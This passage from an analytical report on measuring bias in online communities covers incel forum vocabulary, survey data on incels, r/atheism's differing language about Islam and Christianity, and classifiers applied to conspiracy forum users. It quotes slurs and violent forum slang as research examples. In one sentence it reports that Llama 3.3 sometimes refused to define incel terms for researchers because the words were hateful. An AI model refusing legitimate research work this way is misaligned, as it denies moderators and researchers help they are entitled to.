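contribution ∝ | 1/r₁^(1/3) − 1/r₂^(1/3) |^(3/4)

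Here r₁ is a word's rank on the incel forums and r₂ is its rank in the random comments. The cube roots reduce the influence of very common words such as "the". The published ranks give these relative contributions:

| Word | Rank in random comments | Rank on incel forums | Relative contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| women | 516 | 27 | 0.31 |
| chad | 4,876 | 85 | 0.26 |
| ugly | 2,125 | 117 | 0.21 |
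| personality | 2,217.5 | 213 | 0.17 |
| femoids | 127,622 | 734 | 0.17 |

"Women" comes first in the list of 22 terms, although its rank rose only 19-fold, compared with 174-fold for "femoids". The formula still favours common words, so the list mixes the forums' subjects with their jargon. "Personality" scores as high as "femoids", although only "femoids" is a sign of prejudice.

On the incel forums, the most distinctive word pairs containing "women" were "all women" and "hate women". Writers of the random comments more often mentioned particular groups, such as "pregnant women" and "trans women".

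### Finding new words near known ones

Yoder and colleagues wanted to know how often members of incels.is mentioned different social groups. They had 6.2 million comments from November 2017 to April 2021 and a general list of 19,050 words for groups of people. To add the forum's own words, they trained word2vec on the comments and looked at the 30 nearest neighbours of common group words. They read through the neighbours that occurred at least 1,000 times and kept 84 new terms.

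Adding those 84 terms to the general list raised the number of mentions found from 6.46 million to 8.91 million, an increase of 37.8%. Nearly a quarter of all mentions of women were the community's own derogatory words, which an auditor using only standard group words would have missed.

Farrell and colleagues published a similar method in 2020. According to Yoder and colleagues, Farrell's team collected frequent incel words that were missing from English dictionaries, then expanded the list with an embedding. The dictionary step can't catch "toilet", because every dictionary contains it, but the embedding might if members use the word in the same contexts as other words for women.

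Yoder and colleagues also recorded which verbs and adjectives went with each group, and whether the group was the subject or the object of the verb, which word2vec discards. Jewish people were often the subject of "control", a familiar antisemitic theme. White people were objects of "worship" but also of "hate". The adjectives for women included "young", "fat" and "hot", and those for men included "ugly", "tall" and "short".

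### Lists of parts and lists from users

Klein and Golbeck (2024), in *A Lexicon for Studying Radicalization in Incel Communities*, listed both whole words and the parts from which members build them. Researchers can use the parts to recognise words coined after the list was compiled, provided that members made them from familiar parts. Klein and Golbeck analysed the form and meaning of the most frequent incel words in five of the most active communities from 2016 to 2023. Much of the older material survives only in archives, because the forums no longer exist. Golbeck (2024) reconstructed a nearly complete archive going back to 2016.

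de Kock used information about who writes each word. The data were 4.35 million posts from April to December 2018. Most came from 50 manosphere subreddits, and the rest, for comparison, from forums critical of the manosphere or about mental health. The model treats two words as similar if the same people tend to use them, and two people as similar if they share unusual words or take part in the same discussions. It grouped users by subreddit more accurately than versions without the social information or without changing word meanings. Incel-related groups showed the strongest tendency towards violent language. A word needed more than 20 users to be included, so one prolific member could not put it on the list.

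A related method by de Kock uses social patterns and changes over time to propose in-group words, which experts then check. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 10.3 million posts from incels.is and 9.3 million from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. For each forum, a doctoral researcher who specialised in its rhetoric judged whether each of 3,050 candidate words, seen in a neutral setting, would suggest that the writer was more likely to be a member. The incels.is list yielded 1,401 accepted words and the Stormfront list 399. Only one person judged each full list, although small pilot rounds had shown good agreement.

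Of the 1,401 incel words, 570 contained "pill", "mog", "maxx", "cel", "chad", "cuck" or "oid". A search for those seven parts would miss the other 59%. It would also wrongly flag ordinary words such as "cancel", which contains "cel", and "asteroid", which contains "oid".

### Why a word list ages

Incel forum members coin new words quickly, but their core vocabulary is more stable. The linguist Ksenija Bogetić, quoted by de Kock and colleagues, describes the vocabulary as developing "at a rate that almost escapes linguistic description". Gothard and colleagues found that "women", "chad", "cope" and "normies" kept steady frequencies across three successive forums. But "foid", the word an auditor of prejudice would most want to track, was among the least steady. Its use began to rise in May 2018, and the study's test could not confirm that its frequency was stable.

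*A Multidimensional Computational Analysis of Dehumanization in Incel Discourse* (Baes, Raszewski and colleagues, 2026) found that from 2018 to 2024 members of incels.is moved from general words such as "girl" and "female" towards "foid" and "whore". They also used "incel" and "chad" less, so a researcher who counted only those two words might conclude that the community was becoming milder.

Incel words also spread outside the community. After a man killed ten people with a van in Toronto in April 2018 and praised an "Incel Rebellion" online, "incels" became much more common on Twitter. People now use the "Virgin vs. Chad" meme to compare any two things. In the random Reddit comments that Gothard and colleagues collected, "chad" was already more common than "virgin", although some of those comments must refer to men named Chad or to the country. A word list that is a few years old can therefore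 miss members who use newer words and flag outsiders who have picked up the old ones.

### What language models understand

A language model might solve the problem by working out unfamiliar words from their context. De Kock and colleagues tested seven models on the expert-checked words. The best, Llama 3.3, had an F1 score of 80.0% at deciding whether a word was incel vocabulary. Without the 570 words that contained common parts, the best score fell to 71.0%, which suggests that some of the success came from recognising those parts.

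Llama 3.3 also wrote definitions of incel words, which experts marked. With only the word and an explanation of in-group language, 44.7% of its definitions were correct. With full instructions and ten posts that used the word, 90.3% were correct. Even with more context, the model sometimes took "-cel" to refer to excelling, and in a few cases it refused to answer because the word was hateful.

The model misinterpreted a post that described a film as being about "normies roping and mentalcels going ER", which means ordinary people killing themselves and mentally ill incels committing mass murder. It interpreted the phrase as average people forming romantic relationships and isolated intellectuals feeling extreme distress or rage. A moderator who relied on that interpretation would not have known that the post mentioned suicide or murder.

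The seven models date from late 2023 and 2024, and current ones, which are far more capable, would probably score higher, especially without example posts. The gain from ten example posts is the more lasting result, because an auditor can supply posts for a word too new to be in any model's training data. The auditor still has to notice the word first, which is harder with an ordinary word like "toilet" than with a coined one like "femoid".

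Further training can also help. de Kock and colleagues continued training an older, smaller model on posts from incels.is before teaching it to rate how radical a text was. Its score rose from 56.9% to 62.1% in the best case, although the test texts were mostly jihadist and far-right. Word lists remain in use, however, and *The Radicalization Pipeline*, from November 2026, uses Klein and Golbeck's to track how people adopt incel language.

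### Rankings that a gender test leaves out

WEAT's gender items compare men with women, so they don't show how writers treat tall men differently from short men. The open search used on The Red Pill has the same limit if it compares words for women with words for men. It could show that "manlet", an insult for a short man, is associated more with men than with women, but not that members admire tall men. Height and facial features are also not protected attributes in most countries, so auditors who start from the law have little reason to include them.

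An auditor could test for height bias by comparing tall and short men, but suitable words for the two groups would be hard to find. "Short" also describes hair and messages, and "manlet" is an insult, so finding it near other insults would prove little. Bias about facial features would be even harder to test, because there are few names for groups of men with a particular jaw or nose.

Existing tests can partly detect incels' ranking of men by ethnicity. WEAT's race items compare first names typical of Black and White Americans with pleasant and unpleasant words. Incels' claims are narrower, since they concern which men women find attractive. Members also tend to write "ricecel" or "ethnic" instead of the first names used in standard tests. The "-cel" words are awkward substitutes for those names, because all of them, including "whitecel", describe a man as a failure. The ranking appears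 only in what members write about the groups, such as who "mogs" whom.

A member who calls himself a "manlet" is applying the forum's prejudice to himself, but in an embedding this counts like any other insult to men. Such self-contempt can also hide prejudice against women, because a difference score subtracts contempt for one group from contempt for the other.

This seems to have happened in the study by Baes and colleagues. In 10.3 million posts from incels.is, they compared 60 words for women with 39 for men, such as "incel", "chad" and "simp". They measured how close each word was to ideas such as moral disgust, animals and mental life, and whether the verbs used with it implied deliberate action. On the four measures of dehumanisation combined, women scored only 0.10 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.21. The result was significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.033), and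 none of the four measures showed a reliable difference on its own.

They also report that members evaluated women slightly more negatively than men, but their published averages show a tiny difference in the opposite direction. On both main measures, where a higher score means a more positive view, women averaged higher than men (0.57 against 0.56, and 0.24 against 0.23).

Baes and colleagues warn against concluding that incels treat women and men alike, because their measures are not designed to capture insulting new words, threats or stories. The measures could miss the insult in "foid", a term for women that implies they are less than human, because they depend mainly on the surrounding words, which may be quite ordinary. When the researchers trained a general language model on the forum's 2024 posts and had it complete "Women deserve to be", its top completion changed from "happy" to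 "raped". Testing a matching sentence about men would help to show how much of that violence is specific to women.

Bogetić and colleagues, whom Baes and colleagues cite, read incels' metaphors more closely and found that 52.24% of the dehumanising ones were about women, 26.87% about incels themselves and 20.9% about other men. These percentages fit a total of 67 metaphors, so they are rough, but they suggest that women are the main target and that self-contempt is common.

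### What surveys of incels found

Whittaker and colleagues surveyed 561 incels in the United Kingdom and the United States for the British government's Commission for Countering Extremism. The respondents were more racially diverse and further left than incels' reputation as angry young White men on the far right suggests. They were typically in their mid-twenties, and 42% described themselves as people of colour, about the same as in the US population as a whole. On a ten-item political scale from the Pew Research Center, they were slightly left of centre on average.

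The exception was a group of about 30 people, just over 5% of the sample, who thought violence against people who harm incels was often justified. They chose the right-wing answer on 60% of the items, compared with 45% for everyone else, though the 60% figure is uncertain because the group is so small. The scale covers subjects such as business regulation and support for the poor, and a man can favour welfare spending and still despise women. Consistent with the common picture of incels, respondents reported high levels of misogyny and saw feminists as a primary enemy.

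The survey found less support for violence than *Red Flags and Cherry Picking* (2026) describes. The paper states that members "overwhelmingly voice support" for misogynistic violence. About a quarter of survey respondents said violence against those who harm incels was sometimes or often justified, and the average answer fell between "never" and "rarely". Whittaker and colleagues also cite a smaller survey in which 80% rejected violence, and an analysis of forum posts that classified 1.39% as legitimising it.

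The evidence on mental health is more consistent. *The Dual Pathways Hypothesis of Incel Harm* (2025) reports that more than a third of its sample met the criteria for moderate depression or anxiety, 48% gave the highest possible answer to all three questions on loneliness, and a fifth had suicidal thoughts every day. According to *What Does It Take to Make an Incel*, 64.3% of the 272 incels in another survey reported depressive symptoms. Forum members' own polls show similar problems. In one from 2018, described in *One is the loneliest number*, only a third of 294 respondents said they had friends.

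The Commission for Countering Extremism concluded that a counter-terrorism approach would not often be the most appropriate response. Whittaker and colleagues found that mental health and ideology each predicted harmful attitudes more than twice as strongly as contact with other incels did. These are correlations from a single survey, so they don't show that treating depression would reduce misogyny.

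### Who answers and who posts

No list of all incels exists, so nobody can draw a random sample. Whittaker and colleagues recruited through social media, podcasts and incel forums, and paid participants £20 or $20. They accepted people who said they were incels, over 18 and living in the UK or US. Men who distrust researchers could easily stay away, and the most hostile incels may be among them. Some respondents may also have softened their answers to improve the group's reputation, and others may have lied for the money, although 22.5% of participants donated their payment to charity. *The psychology of incels*, a 2026 review, still describes the body of research as relatively small and varied in method.

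Collections of posts are also skewed toward a small group of users. Yoder and colleagues identified the 5% of users on incels.is who shared the most discussions with other well-connected users. These users, roughly 340 out of 6,819, wrote about as many posts as all the rest combined. They mentioned women proportionally less than other users did, and Black, Jewish and LGBTQ+ people more.

This may explain part of the gap between the survey and the forum. A survey counts each person once, whereas an embedding gives more weight to members who post more. If the most active members are also the most interested in race, the forum will look more racist than its average member. The gap may also be partly due to men from ethnic minorities accepting the ranking that puts them near the bottom. For example, a man who calls himself a "currycel" can still vote for the left.

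### When members may be joking

Forum posts are also unreliable evidence of belief because members often write to amuse or shock each other. Gothard and colleagues argue that humour gives cover to bigotry because readers can't easily tell satire from sincere bigotry. The "Virgin vs. Chad" meme looks like self-mockery because the incel is drawn as thin and pale, with his head hanging. Its female version mocks Becky as a dowdy feminist and Stacy as shallow and promiscuous. Gothard and colleagues compare this with an earlier study of an online game, where men joked about their own failures with women but women were "the ultimate butts of the joke".

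Yoder and colleagues acknowledge that a few mentions of a group may not reflect what members think, but argue that associations repeated across six million posts are more likely to be shared beliefs. That is reasonable, but people also repeat jokes, and members competing to write the most shocking post could produce the same associations without believing them. Text written for outsiders can instead understate members' prejudices. ISD's *Spitting out the blackpill* (2023) examines how incels present themselves on their own wiki, and since about 2019 some have used such pages to describe their views in milder terms. An auditor could get different results from the wiki and the forum even if the same people wrote both.

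Whether members are being ironic matters a great deal for judging what they believe or might do, but less for describing the forum's language. "Foid" is a dehumanising word for women even in a joke, and newcomers who read it can't know which members are serious. Anonymous survey answers give a partial check on members' beliefs, because respondents have no audience to amuse. The answers support taking the forums' misogyny seriously, but give much less support for reading the praise of mass murder as most members' real opinion.

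## r/atheism: uneven treatment of Islam and Christianity

In the two searches from King's College London, many of the r/atheism words that lean towards Islam concern war, violence and crime, while those that lean towards Christianity are more often neutral religious terms. An outsider might instead expect members to criticise all religions about equally, since atheists reject every god, or to be hardest on Christianity, since many members of an English-language forum grew up with it.

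The forum calls itself "the web's largest atheist forum" and had about 2.5 million members when Ferrer and colleagues studied it. They expected its biases to be less obvious than those of r/TheRedPill or r/The_Donald, because it did not have the same reputation for prejudice in the news.

### Violence for one religion, theology for the other

The table lists some of the cluster labels from the conference version of the search, which used only adjectives, and the average sentiment of each cluster's words, from −1 to +1.

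| Label | Rank for Islam | Rank for Christianity | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geographical names | 1 | 39 | 0 |
| Crime, law and order | 2 | 40 | −0.085 |
| Politeness | 4 | none | −0.134 |
| Calm, violent or angry | 5 | none | −0.140 |
| Religion and the supernatural | 13 | 1 | 0.003 |
| Old, new and young | none | 3 | 0.079 |
| Anatomy and physiology | 22 | 4 | 0 |

The words more closely associated with Islam included "uncivilized", "misogynistic", "terroristic" and "antisemitic", which were all grouped under the crime label, as well as "oppressive" and "totalitarian". The words associated with Christianity included "presbyterian", "anglican", "unbaptized" and "eternal". The negative averages are fairly mild compared with r/The_Donald, where the words under "General ethics" for Hispanic names averaged −0.349.

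In the journal version, which also covered nouns and verbs, Ferrer-Aran and colleagues kept 516 words for Islam and 381 for Christianity. They report that 20.8% of the clusters for Islam concerned warfare, 14.3% violence or anger, and 10.4% crime. Another 39% were names. Almost half of the clusters for Christianity had the label "Religion", and the next most common labels were personal names (13.1%), speech (9.3%) and ethics (6.5%). The most frequent clusters included "heaven", "sin" and "teachings" for Christianity, and "attack", "offensive" and "violence" for Islam. The "violence" cluster also contained "terrorism", "jihad" and "extremism".

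Ferrer and colleagues think this suggests Islamophobia, but add that somebody would have to read the words in context to confirm it. They call their analysis "more suggestive than conclusive", especially on this forum, because members discuss many religions, which may affect the embedding.

### How the method could exaggerate the gap

The chart's percentages for Islam don't fit the 188 clusters that the search produced. The smallest total that fits them is 77. For Christianity, the search produced 178 clusters, and the smallest total that fits is 107. The chart probably leaves out clusters that the USAS dictionary couldn't label and some with rare labels. If these totals are right, the chart omits 59% of the clusters for Islam and 40% of those for Christianity.

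This could matter a lot, because USAS is likely to recognise "heaven" as a religious word but may not recognise "hadith", a report of something Muhammad said or did. Much of what members write about Islamic belief could then be missing from the chart, and warfare and crime would make up a larger share of the rest. As a share of all 188 clusters, the three violent themes would make up about 19% instead of 45%.

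The group words for the two religions also differ in kind. Both papers took them from earlier research. The 18 words for Islam include four titles of rulers or leaders ("emir", "sultan", "ayatollah" and "sheik"), two items of dress ("turban" and "veil") and two branches often named in war reporting ("sunni" and "shiite"). The 15 words for Christianity include "salvation", "resurrection", "trinity" and "baptism", but not "pope", "priest" or "crusade". The average arrow for Islam should therefore be closer to politics, and the one for Christianity closer to theology, even when the writers prefer neither religion. Including "priest" might have moved the Christian average closer to words about child abuse, a subject atheists are likely to raise.

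The difference score also hides any contempt that members have for both religions. Members could therefore be harsh about Christianity even though the words most distinctive of it are neutral, because they may use the same harsh words for Islam.

Some of the neutral labels may be misleading. "Biological", "evolutionary" and "genetic" leaned towards Christianity, and USAS classed them as anatomy, but on an atheist forum they probably come from disputes with creationists. In the journal version, the most frequent cluster was the one around "evolution", with more than 259,000 uses.

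The sentiment program has similar trouble with religious vocabulary. It rates "heaven" and "gift" as pleasant words, though a member who writes about heaven may well be mocking the idea. The only positive cluster shown for Islam was "honour", which could easily come from discussions of honour killings. Ferrer-Aran and colleagues class "insult" as related to violence, but it might equally come from arguments about whether cartoons of Muhammad insult Muslims.

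### Names in the news

Names such as "ali", "abdul" and "omar" dominate the clusters with the strongest bias towards Islam. The first cluster also contains "ayaan" and "hirsi", so it refers to Ayaan Hirsi Ali, a former Muslim known for criticising Islam and practices such as forced marriage. Her name leans towards Islam because she talks about Islam. Many members probably admired her, so the position of her name is not evidence of hostility towards her.

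The "omar" cluster also contains "ahmed" and "sheikh". Ferrer-Aran and colleagues think it refers to Ahmed Omar Saeed Sheikh, a British militant who kidnapped Western tourists in India in 1994. That is possible, but "omar" and "ahmed" are very common names and "sheikh" is also a title, so the words could form a cluster without referring to any one person.

Ferrer-Aran and colleagues suggest that members discuss Islam through particular people and events, and Christianity through its doctrines. This makes sense if many members know Christianity from church and family but Islam mainly from the news, since news about any religion mentions violence more often than its services do. A better comparison would match the subjects, for example comments on attacks by Muslims with comments on attacks by Christians.

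Both papers date the comments to 2008 and 2009, which would help show what news members were reading, but those dates look wrong. The dataset contains 8.67 million comments by 699,994 people, or almost 12,000 comments a day if they were written over two years. r/The_Donald had only about a third as many authors in 2015 and 2016, during Trump's first campaign, when Reddit was much larger. Ferrer and colleagues also say they used all the comments available for each forum, and r/atheism stayed open after 2009, so its data should include later comments.

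"2008–2009" may be a misprint for "2008–2019", but neither paper makes clear which is correct. Anyone with the data could check by searching for "Brexit", a word nobody used before 2012. If the comments do cover a decade, they include the rise of Islamic State and its attacks in Europe. An embedding of the whole period can't show whether the association with violence rose after an attack and then faded, as it should if members were mostly reacting to events.

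### The same association in general text

The association of Islam with violence is also common outside the forum. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, describes a test of a model trained mostly on general web text. The researchers had it continue phrases such as "Christians are" for six groups, including Muslims and atheists, and collected 800 short continuations for each. "Violent", "terrorism" and "terrorist" appeared at a higher rate with Islam than with other religions, and were among the model's 40 most favoured words for Islam.

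This makes it unlikely that members of r/atheism invented the association, but it doesn't show whether they make it more strongly than other people do. The two studies are hard to compare because they measured association differently, and the GPT-3 prompts named believers while the Reddit lists mixed believers with doctrines, dress and rulers. Running the Reddit search on the Google News embedding with the same religious words would give a more direct comparison. The King's College researchers had already searched that embedding for gender biases, but they don't report a search for religious ones.

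The researchers used WEAT on r/atheism only to check the clusters that their search had found, not to test traits listed in advance. A predefined test would probably have found the main theme, since "terrorism" and "attack" are obvious trait words to include. But an auditor who assumed that atheists view all religions alike might not have run it. That failure would differ from the one on r/TheRedPill, where the standard lists had no words for what members believed.

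### Atheism as an online subculture

In *Unorganized atheism and the secular movement*, the sociologists Lundmark and LeDrew (2019) compared discussions on r/atheism with the rhetoric of atheist organisations and leading figures. They found that both had similar ideas about what rationality is and how religious people depart from it. Forum members disagreed about how to relate to religion and religious people, and the same disagreement exists within the organisations. Belonging seemed to matter to forum members as much as activists' practical goals did.

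The belief that religious people are irrational may be the forum's most widespread bias, and it is a judgement of people as well as doctrines. Members can apply it to Christians and Muslims alike, so a search that compares the two religions is likely to miss it. An auditor could look for it by comparing words for believers with words for atheists.

Many of r/atheism's ideas came from New Atheism, a movement that drew a large following in the early 2000s and has since lost much of it. Religion Watch's *Whatever happened to the atheist movement?* (2025) describes the movement's emphasis on science and its use of celebrities such as Richard Dawkins and Christopher Hitchens in the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those attacks gave the movement's members an obvious reason to discuss Islam in connection with terrorism.

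Atheists disagree about whether this became prejudice. Canadian Atheist's *Atheism, white nationalism, and anti-Muslim hate in Canada* (2017) accuses prominent New Atheists of portraying Islam as uniquely evil and threatening, and their followers of excusing it. In *Public atheism and 'Islamophobia' on Twitter*, Nixon examines popular tweets by figures who often face this accusation and tries to distinguish secular criticism of religious intolerance from support for Islamophobia.

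On the other side, *The definitive refutation of those who say atheists are bigoted and alt-right* (2018), a post on Why Evolution Is True, responds to the writer Chris Stedman by citing Phil Zuckerman's 2009 review of social science, which found atheists less prejudiced than believers on several measures. The post notes that the review was nine years old but calls it unlikely that atheists had become more conservative since then. A review of atheists in general also can't show what a forum's most active members are like.

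A similar argument concerns sexism in the atheist movement, which Landon Schnabel and three colleagues discuss in a chapter on gender and atheism. Why Evolution Is True's *Another plaint about sexism-ridden New Atheism* (2017) objects that the chapter relies on anecdotes and ignores misogyny elsewhere. It also points out that fewer women than men are atheists, which could help explain why few women lead atheist groups. Nobody in this dispute measured the language of r/atheism, and the King's College researchers searched it only for religious bias. The gender group words they used on r/TheRedPill could also be used to test r/atheism for gender bias.

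Atheists also differ among themselves. LeDrew (2015), in *Diversity in American Atheism*, attributes the variety among American atheists to the history of their organisations and the role of the internet. Atheists elsewhere may have left a different religion. *Arabs and Atheism* (2019) studied about 450 Twitter accounts heavily involved in Arabic discussions of atheism, where the religion people had left was mainly Islam. If former Muslims write many of r/atheism's comments about Islam, some of the harshest may come from people describing their own families and governments.

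### Criticising a religion and disliking its followers

Atheists often reply to charges of Islamophobia that criticising a religion is not prejudice against its followers. Someone can think the Koran is false and harmful, say so rudely, and still treat Muslim neighbours fairly. The European Union takes a similar position, as Uzarevic, Saroglou and Pichon (2020) note in *Rejecting Opposite Ideologies without Discriminating against Ideological Opponents?* Its 2013 guidelines on freedom of religion protect the right to express opinions about any belief, but prohibit discrimination against people for their beliefs.

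The reply is a good answer to the word clusters, because an embedding can't make this distinction. Consider three invented comments:

- The Koran justifies violence.
- Muslims are violent.
- Muslims are the main victims of this violence.

The first comment criticises a text, the second expresses prejudice and the third is sympathetic, but all three bring "violence" closer to the group words for Islam. An auditor could learn a little more by running the search twice, once with words for the religion, such as "islam" and "koran", and once with words for its followers. The second and third comments would still look much the same.

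In *Toward Inclusivity*, Aldreabi, Chhangani and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the categories by reading whole comments. Their Reddit data came from *Using Deep Learning to Detect Islamophobia on Reddit*, in which Aldreabi, Lee and Blackburn (2023) trained a classifier to decide only whether a comment was Islamophobic. Annotators for the 2024 study labelled 49% of 2,000 comments as general discussion, 33% as criticism of Islamic teachings or figures, and 18% as comments against Muslims. Criticism could include offensive language if it concerned doctrines or historical figures and not Muslims as a whole.

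The annotators agreed closely, which suggests that people can apply the distinction consistently. Sentiment barely distinguishes the two, however, since a sentiment model rated 86% of the criticism and 95% of the comments against Muslims as negative. The negative averages on r/atheism are therefore consistent with either. Classifiers trained on the three classes did much better, with F1 scores up to 0.88. Aldreabi and colleagues' method could be used on r/atheism, but their percentages can't be applied to it because they don't say how many of the comments came from there.

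Sorting comments one at a time would still miss selective criticism. A member could write only about doctrine but condemn Islam for teachings they excuse in Christianity. Each comment would pass as legitimate, and the prejudice would be visible only when comparing the member's comments on the two religions.

### How atheists treat believers

The psychologists Uzarevic, Saroglou and Muñoz-García (2019) tested whether atheists make the distinction in practice. For *Are Atheists Unprejudiced?*, they surveyed 1,158 adults in the United Kingdom, France and Spain, including 378 atheists, 246 agnostics and 375 Christians. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards several groups and how much they would like a member of each as a neighbour, a political representative or a spouse.

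Atheists and agnostics liked Catholics less than Christians did, and less than they liked Buddhists or Chinese people. (Agnostics in Spain were an exception.) Nonbelievers as a group did not differ reliably from Christians in their attitudes to Muslims in any of the three countries. Atheists, agnostics and Christians all liked Muslims less than they liked Buddhists or Chinese people, so atheists' coolness towards Muslims does not seem distinctive.

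Members of an atheist forum may be more hostile to religion than the average atheist, so the survey's results on antireligious views are more relevant to r/atheism. The survey measured these views with statements such as "Faith is an expression of a weak personality". In the United Kingdom and France, people who agreed more strongly with these statements also disliked both Muslims and Catholics more, and the relationship was similarly strong for both groups. In Spain, it held for Catholics but not for Muslims. These results fit a general hostility to religion better than a special hostility to Islam.

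The survey relied on self-reports, and most participants were young. Many came from online recruitment sites, and the Spanish sample consisted of students. In the 2020 experiments, Uzarevic and colleagues measured behaviour instead. They showed 1,849 people in the United Kingdom and France a note from a student who hoped to win a voucher for a print shop. The student mentioned either going to church on Sundays as a Christian or going hiking. The student wanted to print either a course syllabus or material promoting Christianity and a Christian vision of society.

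Participants then solved simple sums. Each correct answer added a euro to either this student's voucher or an unknown student's, depending on which column the participant chose it from. The table shows the average share of correct answers that went to the student who wrote the note.

| Participants | Christian promoting the faith | Christian printing a syllabus | Hiker printing a syllabus |
|---|---|---|---|
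| UK atheists | 25% | 70% | 72% |
| UK agnostics | 37% | 68% | 70% |
| UK Christians | 68% | 71% | 74% |
| French atheists | 32% | 56% | 66% |
| French agnostics | 37% | 61% | 61% |
| French Christians | 62% | 75% | 77% |

British atheists refused to support the cause but treated the Christian almost exactly like the hiker when both wanted a syllabus. This strongly supports the atheists' reply. French atheists were a partial exception, because they gave the Christian 10 points less than the hiker for the same purpose. Uzarevic and colleagues suggest that France's strong tradition of keeping religion out of public life might explain this.

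Their second experiment, with 215 people on the French island of Réunion, compared the help participants gave to a Christian who wanted to attend an anti-abortion protest, one going to a religious assembly and one visiting a brother. Only 52 participants were atheists or agnostics, spread over four conditions, so the averages for that group are very uncertain. Across the whole sample, people with stronger antireligious views gave less help for the assembly as well as the protest, even though worship doesn't threaten anyone's rights.

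American results are less favourable to atheists. In *Prejudice toward Christians and atheists among members of nonreligious groups* (Van Cappellen and LaBouff, 2020), 68 atheists and 69 agnostics played an online ball-tossing game with three other players they believed were real people: one from an atheist walking group, one from a Christian walking group and one from neither. The researchers counted each participant's first six throws, so a fair player would throw twice to each. They report that participants excluded the Christian player, although nothing in the game concerned religion. American atheists are a smaller minority than British ones, and many have had bad experiences with Christians, which may explain some of the contrast with Britain.

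None of these experiments used a Muslim target, but an earlier one by van der Noll and colleagues, summarised by Uzarevic and colleagues, did. Westerners in general gave less help to a Muslim student campaigning for an illiberal cause than to a non-Muslim student doing the same, while atheists were equally unwilling to help either. On this evidence, atheists show some prejudice against believers but little sign of singling out Muslims. That makes the news and the choice of group words more likely explanations for at least part of the gap on r/atheism. However, none of the studies sampled the forum's members, who may differ from other atheists.

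### The public's distrust of atheists

Atheists also face widespread prejudice. Gervais and colleagues (2017) gave people in 13 countries a description of a man who tortured animals as a child and later murdered homeless people. They asked some participants whether he was more likely to be a teacher, or a teacher who doesn't believe in God. For others, the second option was a teacher who is a religious believer. The second option can never be more likely, because anyone who fits it is also a teacher. But people chose it about twice as often when it mentioned atheism as when it mentioned belief, which suggests that they found an atheist murderer easier to imagine. Even atheists tended to make this mistake.

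In the United States, too, atheists still face more prejudice than many religious groups, the sociologist Fanhao Nie says in PsyPost's *New study links Christian nationalism to increased prejudice against atheists* (2023). Nie found that Christian nationalists had more negative attitudes towards atheists, though the link tended to be weaker among Black Americans in states where Christian nationalism was stronger.

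This gives some people a practical reason to go online. *Southern, Secular, and Secret* (Urich, 2016) describes a lawyer in the Deep South who hid his atheism because he believed his livelihood depended on his reputation. In November 2013 he asked for advice on Reddit under the name SouthernTeapot, and wrote that he was scared to post. Members with similar experiences have reasons to resent Christianity that are unrelated to Islam, which makes the search's results for the two religions more surprising.

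An auditor who starts from the public's prejudice against atheists would use "atheist" as a group word and "immoral" as a trait word. On r/atheism, this test would probably show that members reject the stereotype, but it would not measure how they write about Muslims, because the word sets contain no words for Muslims. Audits that cover several religions, like the one for GPT-3, avoid this problem as long as the auditor also considers that atheists can be prejudiced themselves.

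## Conspiracy forum users and queer communities: one detector for everyone, tested

Platforms and researchers often run one classifier over many communities, which assumes that words and style mean the same thing in all of them. On Reddit, a model trained on many subreddits at once is worse at recognising visitors to a conspiracy forum than models trained on one subreddit each. Toxicity classifiers flag posts containing queer slang and reclaimed slurs as hostile when community members consider those posts harmless.

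### Recognising conspiracy forum users elsewhere

r/conspiracy is the largest Reddit forum about conspiracy theories. Corso, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Among Us*, asked whether people who comment there also write differently from others when they discuss food, films or the news. They collected more than 500 million comments from 2013 to 2023 on 22 of Reddit's most popular subreddits, and kept only people with at least 20 comments in the subreddit concerned.

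Anyone who had ever commented on r/conspiracy counted as "conspiracy-engaged", including people who went there once to argue. The group therefore includes many more people than the forum's regulars. This group's members wrote about 37% of the r/news comments in the data.

The researchers measured style with LIWC-22, a program that counts words from fixed dictionaries, such as swear words or words about anger, illness and death. They averaged 110 of these measures over each person's comments in a subreddit. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to separate the conspiracy-engaged people from others. The two groups were the same size, so random guessing would be right half the time.

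Separate models for each subreddit recognised conspiracy-engaged people with a median accuracy of 87% (range 78% to 95%). The same procedure was much less accurate at recognising people who had commented on r/MensRights (69%) or on the general forum r/AskReddit (60%). A single model trained on all 22 subreddits recognised conspiracy-engaged people with 76% accuracy. The separate models outperformed it by 2.5 to 17 percentage points, depending on the subreddit.

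An invented example shows how pooling can do this. Suppose anger words make up 1% of what a typical person writes on r/food and 2% of what a conspiracy-engaged person writes there, while on r/news the figures are 3% and 4%. A cut-off of 1.5% separates the two groups on r/food, and one of 3.5% separates them on r/news, but no single cut-off works on both. In the real data, anger was a useful sign on r/food, r/DIY and similar hobby forums, where most people write calmly.

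Subtracting each forum's average would solve the problem in this example. It wouldn't help with measures that indicate opposite things on different forums, and Corso and colleagues found several of those. Longer comments, for instance, suggested a conspiracy-engaged writer in some subreddits and an ordinary one in others.

Corso and colleagues conclude that conspiracy-engaged people adapt their language to each community. They may well, since people on political forums also adjusted to the local tone. But in the invented example, conspiracy-engaged users differ from other users by exactly the same amount in every community, and the pooled model still fails. Some of the gap could therefore come from differences between the forums rather than from adaptation.

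Either way, an auditor can learn little about a particular community from an overall accuracy figure. A moderator of a subreddit where the pooled model loses 17 points would need results broken down by subreddit to learn of the drop before using the model.

### What the 87% means

The models were about as accurate for people with one comment on r/conspiracy as for people with more than 100. If they were detecting a conspiratorial way of thinking, they should have recognised regulars more easily than one-time commenters. The models also worked on comments people had written before their first visit, and accuracy rose by only 2.9 points between the earliest and latest of those comments. Both results suggest that people who visit the forum differ from others in fairly stable ways.

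Differences in how much people post might explain part of the result. An average over 2,000 comments is steadier than an average over 20, and a random forest can learn to pick out steady profiles. If people who comment on r/conspiracy post more than others, the models may partly be detecting heavy posters. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people who comment on r/AskReddit probably also post more than others, and the models could barely identify them.

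None of the 110 measures captures bias. Like a toxicity score, they don't show who a person's anger is about, so an auditor looking for prejudice would have to go back to the comments.

Dictionary categories are also easy to misread. The category "mental", which was important on r/science and r/news, covers mental health, with words such as "bipolar" and "addiction", according to the appendix by Corso and colleagues. They nevertheless interpret it as a sign of reasoning. The category "sexual" includes the word "gay", so a man who mentions on r/food that he is gay raises his score for sexual language.

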